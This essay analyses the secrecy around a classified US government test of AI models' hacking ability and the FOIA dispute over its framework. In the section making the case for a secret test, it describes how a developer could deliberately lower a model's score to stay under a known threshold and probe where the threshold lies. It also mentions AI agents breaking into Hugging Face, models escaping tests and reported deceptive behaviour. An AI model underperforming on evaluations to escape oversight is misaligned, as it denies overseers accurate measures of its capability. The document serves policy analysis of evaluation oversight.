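Nobody seems to have measured how many reviewers a dangerous-capability evaluation needs. The closest evidence comes from medical journals. In an experiment reported in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with deliberate mistakes to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found no more than three of the nine major errors in each paper, and training made little difference.

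If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting any given flaw, five working independently will find 83% of the flaws. But reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose an evaluation has 100 flaws, of which 80 are visible only to biologists and 20 only to statisticians. Five biologists would find about 67 of them. Adding five more biologists would raise the total to 78, while adding five statisticians would raise it to 83.

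A review panel's size and mix of expertise both matter, and a company may not know which specialists it needs. The five experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher were right about it, but their published report didn't cover the part of the system that Matt Blaze later defeated.

A closed panel can at least estimate how many flaws it has missed, using a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Two reviewers work separately and then compare their lists. If the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists, the second found half of the first's flaws and so probably catches about half of all flaws. The total would then be about 20. The two have found 16 between them, so about four remain.

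A company could publish these numbers without revealing the flaws themselves. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers notice the same easy mistakes and miss the same hard ones, so the two should come from different fields, and preferably from different organisations.

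## What happens when a government keeps its evaluation secret?

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The public still hasn't seen the test, the score that counts as dangerous, any results, or the seven-page document that explains how companies take part. A government has good reasons to hide the test questions and some reason to hide the exact score, but it is much harder to see whom it protects by hiding how companies take part.

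### What the order set up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking skill and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

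The other job was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, and there is no limit on how long those partners can then have the model before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

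The order rules out using this section to create compulsory licensing. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a model but can't stop the NSA from judging it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Refusing may also be difficult in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department gave the company ninety minutes to comply, and customers worldwide lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each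 one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that this amounts to "soft compliance", because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

### Rules for invited companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

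The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Some of the contents leaked within hours. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meeting, who said the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or that risk. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

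Five Democratic senators had already complained about shifting, improvised rules. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), they asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework. They also asked it to explain its current policy within 30 days in an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary".

### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It filed on 7 August, got no documents, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Later that month it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

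On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies and withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it.

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
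| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers about which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Either the official was wrong, or somebody classified the document later, probably after the invited companies had read it. The exemption for privileged communications also fits poorly. One part of it protects internal deliberation, but courts have generally refused to let agencies use that part to hide policies they have actually adopted. The government is also relying on a stronger part, which protects a president's communications.

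The government identified the draft order as the record covering its legal authority, so it hasn't publicly explained that authority. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the date on the framework, which suggests officials were deciding who could use the most capable models before they had finished writing the rules.

The office also said that it couldn't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. A judge can read the records in private and disagree, though judges usually defer to officials on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November, and there appears to have been no ruling or release since.

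### The case for a secret test

Most public hacking tests reuse old competition puzzles or flaws that programmers have already fixed. The NSA could build a much better test from flaws that nobody has fixed and methods that its own hackers still use. Nobody outside the government knows whether it has done so. Publishing such a test would give those flaws and methods to every other country's hackers. In the 1970s, the agency wanted IBM to keep quiet about differential cryptanalysis for a similar reason.

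Hiding the threshold makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it. Suppose a model would score 64% on the secret test and the threshold is 60%. A developer that knows the threshold can train the model down to 59% and escape the review with a product that is nearly as good. If the developer knows only that the threshold lies between 40% and 70%, with every value equally likely, a model that scores 59% still has a 63% chance of being subject to review. To cut that chance to 10%, the developer would have to lower the score to 43%, which would probably spoil the model for customers who want help with software.

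However, this protection weakens with use, because the order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, and each answer narrows the range where the threshold could be. If a company estimates from its own tests that two of its models score 52% and 61%, and learns that only the second is covered, it knows the threshold is probably between those scores. Large developers will ask most often, so the companies with the most to gain from avoiding the threshold will learn the most about where it is, while everyone else remains uninformed.

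Secrecy may also protect the models. Thieves could learn from a published result which unreleased model was most worth stealing, and from a list of trusted partners whose computers to break into. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems already creates a target. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies that expected leaks could stay out of it.

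### What outsiders can't check

Errors in a secret test can go unnoticed for a long time. Outside reviewers have found wrong answers, broken grading software and weak elicitation in published tests, and there is no reason to think a classified one is free of them. If the NSA's grading software rejects correct solutions, a model that is dangerously good at hacking will look harmless. The opposite error could needlessly delay a useful model, and its developer might never find out why.

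The NSA's director helps set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, argues that, as a result, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

Critics also worry about arbitrary decisions. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee the programme without seeing its terms, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. The public can't tell whether officials chose trusted partners on merit or as a favour. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Published criteria would make misuse of this scheme easier to spot, though the earlier retaliation isn't evidence that any has occurred.

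The secrecy is also unfair to companies that weren't consulted. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups from the left and right argued that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could entrench them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. This probably matters little to a developer whose models are far from the frontier. But a developer close to the frontier, unlike the three companies that edited the draft, has to plan a launch without knowing whether to allow for a month of government testing.

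Other governments have the same difficulty. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer presumably matters to Britain's AISI, which missed the chance to test two American models before their release in September.

Secrecy also keeps useful information from safety researchers. Protect Democracy points out that OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents involved. Researchers trying to prevent another break-in could learn from both, but they can't find out whether the government's review includes any check for models that escape from a test.

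### Separating the questions from the rules

The two sides are closer than the lawsuit makes them look, because hardly anyone is demanding the test questions. Protect Democracy told the court that it wasn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, and asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The senators suggested a classified annex, which would also keep the test secret.

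| Part of the review | Who could misuse it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Attackers, developers and the models themselves | Wrong answers and unrealistic tasks |
| Exact threshold | Developers aiming just below it | Whether the line is too high or too low |
| Description in words of a covered model | Hardly anyone | Whether it leaves out dangerous models |
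| Steps, deadlines and appeals | Hardly anyone | Whether officials treat companies alike |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Perhaps an impostor | Whether the criteria are fair |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves looking for a way to reach a model | Whether officials followed the criteria |
| Results for unreleased models | Thieves choosing a target | Whether decisions follow from the scores |

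Publishing the description would let people debate decisions such as the exclusion of open models. Criminals would learn nothing from that exclusion, because they already know that they can download an open model and strip out its safeguards. Defenders could say that a review shouldn't hold back open research, and critics could say that the review misses the models that nobody can recall. People can have this debate now only because somebody told a reporter about the exclusion.

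The government could also publish yearly figures without naming any model or partner. These might include how many models it had tested, how many were covered, how long each review took and how many proposed partners it had turned down. The figures would be of almost no use to a thief, but they would show whether reviews were running past 30 days or officials were rejecting most proposed partners.

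The seven pages may mix harmless procedure with sensitive detail, in which case officials could black out the detail and publish the rest. Even the born-secret law on nuclear weapons is public, so a physicist can read what it forbids.

### Would cleared assessors satisfy both sides?

In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Liu proposes giving a second group of experts access to the secret evaluations. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to assess the evaluations. These centres already do security work for the government and have suitable staff and buildings. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

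Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe the functions a partner has to perform, so a company could see whether it qualified.

This would give defenders of secrecy nearly everything they want, because the test would stay in secure buildings among people with clearances. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money but thinks this is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time could still be a problem if the assessor has to finish within the same 30 days.

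Critics would get less, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and largely fund the assessors. The assessors could still find a faulty task or a badly chosen threshold, which is better than having nobody check. But they would be independent only of the AI companies, and not very independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The outside experts who reviewed Skipjack were in a similar position, since they relied heavily on the NSA's analysis.

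The published criteria would cover only trusted partners. Koopman's complaint was about the label "covered frontier model", and a company still couldn't see or contest the test behind it. A few additions would help a lot. The government could publicly describe in words what makes a model covered, and let a developer appeal to the assessors. The assessors could report each year how many faults they had found and how many the NSA had fixed. If the NSA overruled them, they could disclose that without explaining the technical dispute.

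### Laws that make companies publish

US state and European rules instead require AI companies to publish by default and to justify anything they leave out. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, give the results and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

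A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely.

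The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates what regulators see from what the public sees. Companies that sign it send the European AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, redacted only where national security law requires it. An American developer might have to leave a classified NSA result out of that report. Companies publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

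An obvious weakness of these rules is that each company writes its own thresholds and makes the first decision about what to redact. In California, officials don't automatically receive the unredacted version. But a reader who learns that a company removed a paragraph for cybersecurity reasons can at least ask whether the reason is plausible. The index in the Protect Democracy case does something similar for federal records. It gave the public the framework's title, date and length, which the White House had not volunteered in three months.

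None of these rules requires a government to publish its own tests. If federal officials voluntarily followed California's standard, they would release the seven pages with some passages blacked out and a short reason beside each.

### What Britain's institute publishes

AISI has access to sensitive models and works with the intelligence services, but it publishes a good deal. In 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use or criticise. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on tests of more than 30 models, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It also described the first model to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. These findings show policymakers how quickly the danger is growing without giving attackers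 a method.

The institute also publishes unwelcome findings. 高 notes that shortly before the White House meeting in August, it released a report on deceptive behaviour and autonomous attacks by leading models.

However, AISI keeps many of its tasks and the details of its methods private, partly so that developers can't prepare for them. Outsiders can check its public software and its reasoning, but they have to trust many of its scores.

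The US government used to publish similar results. In December 2024, its AI safety institute, then part of NIST, released a joint report with the British on OpenAI's o1. The Americans gave the model 40 public hacking challenges and reported that it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. Officials had therefore published by choice and were free to stop.
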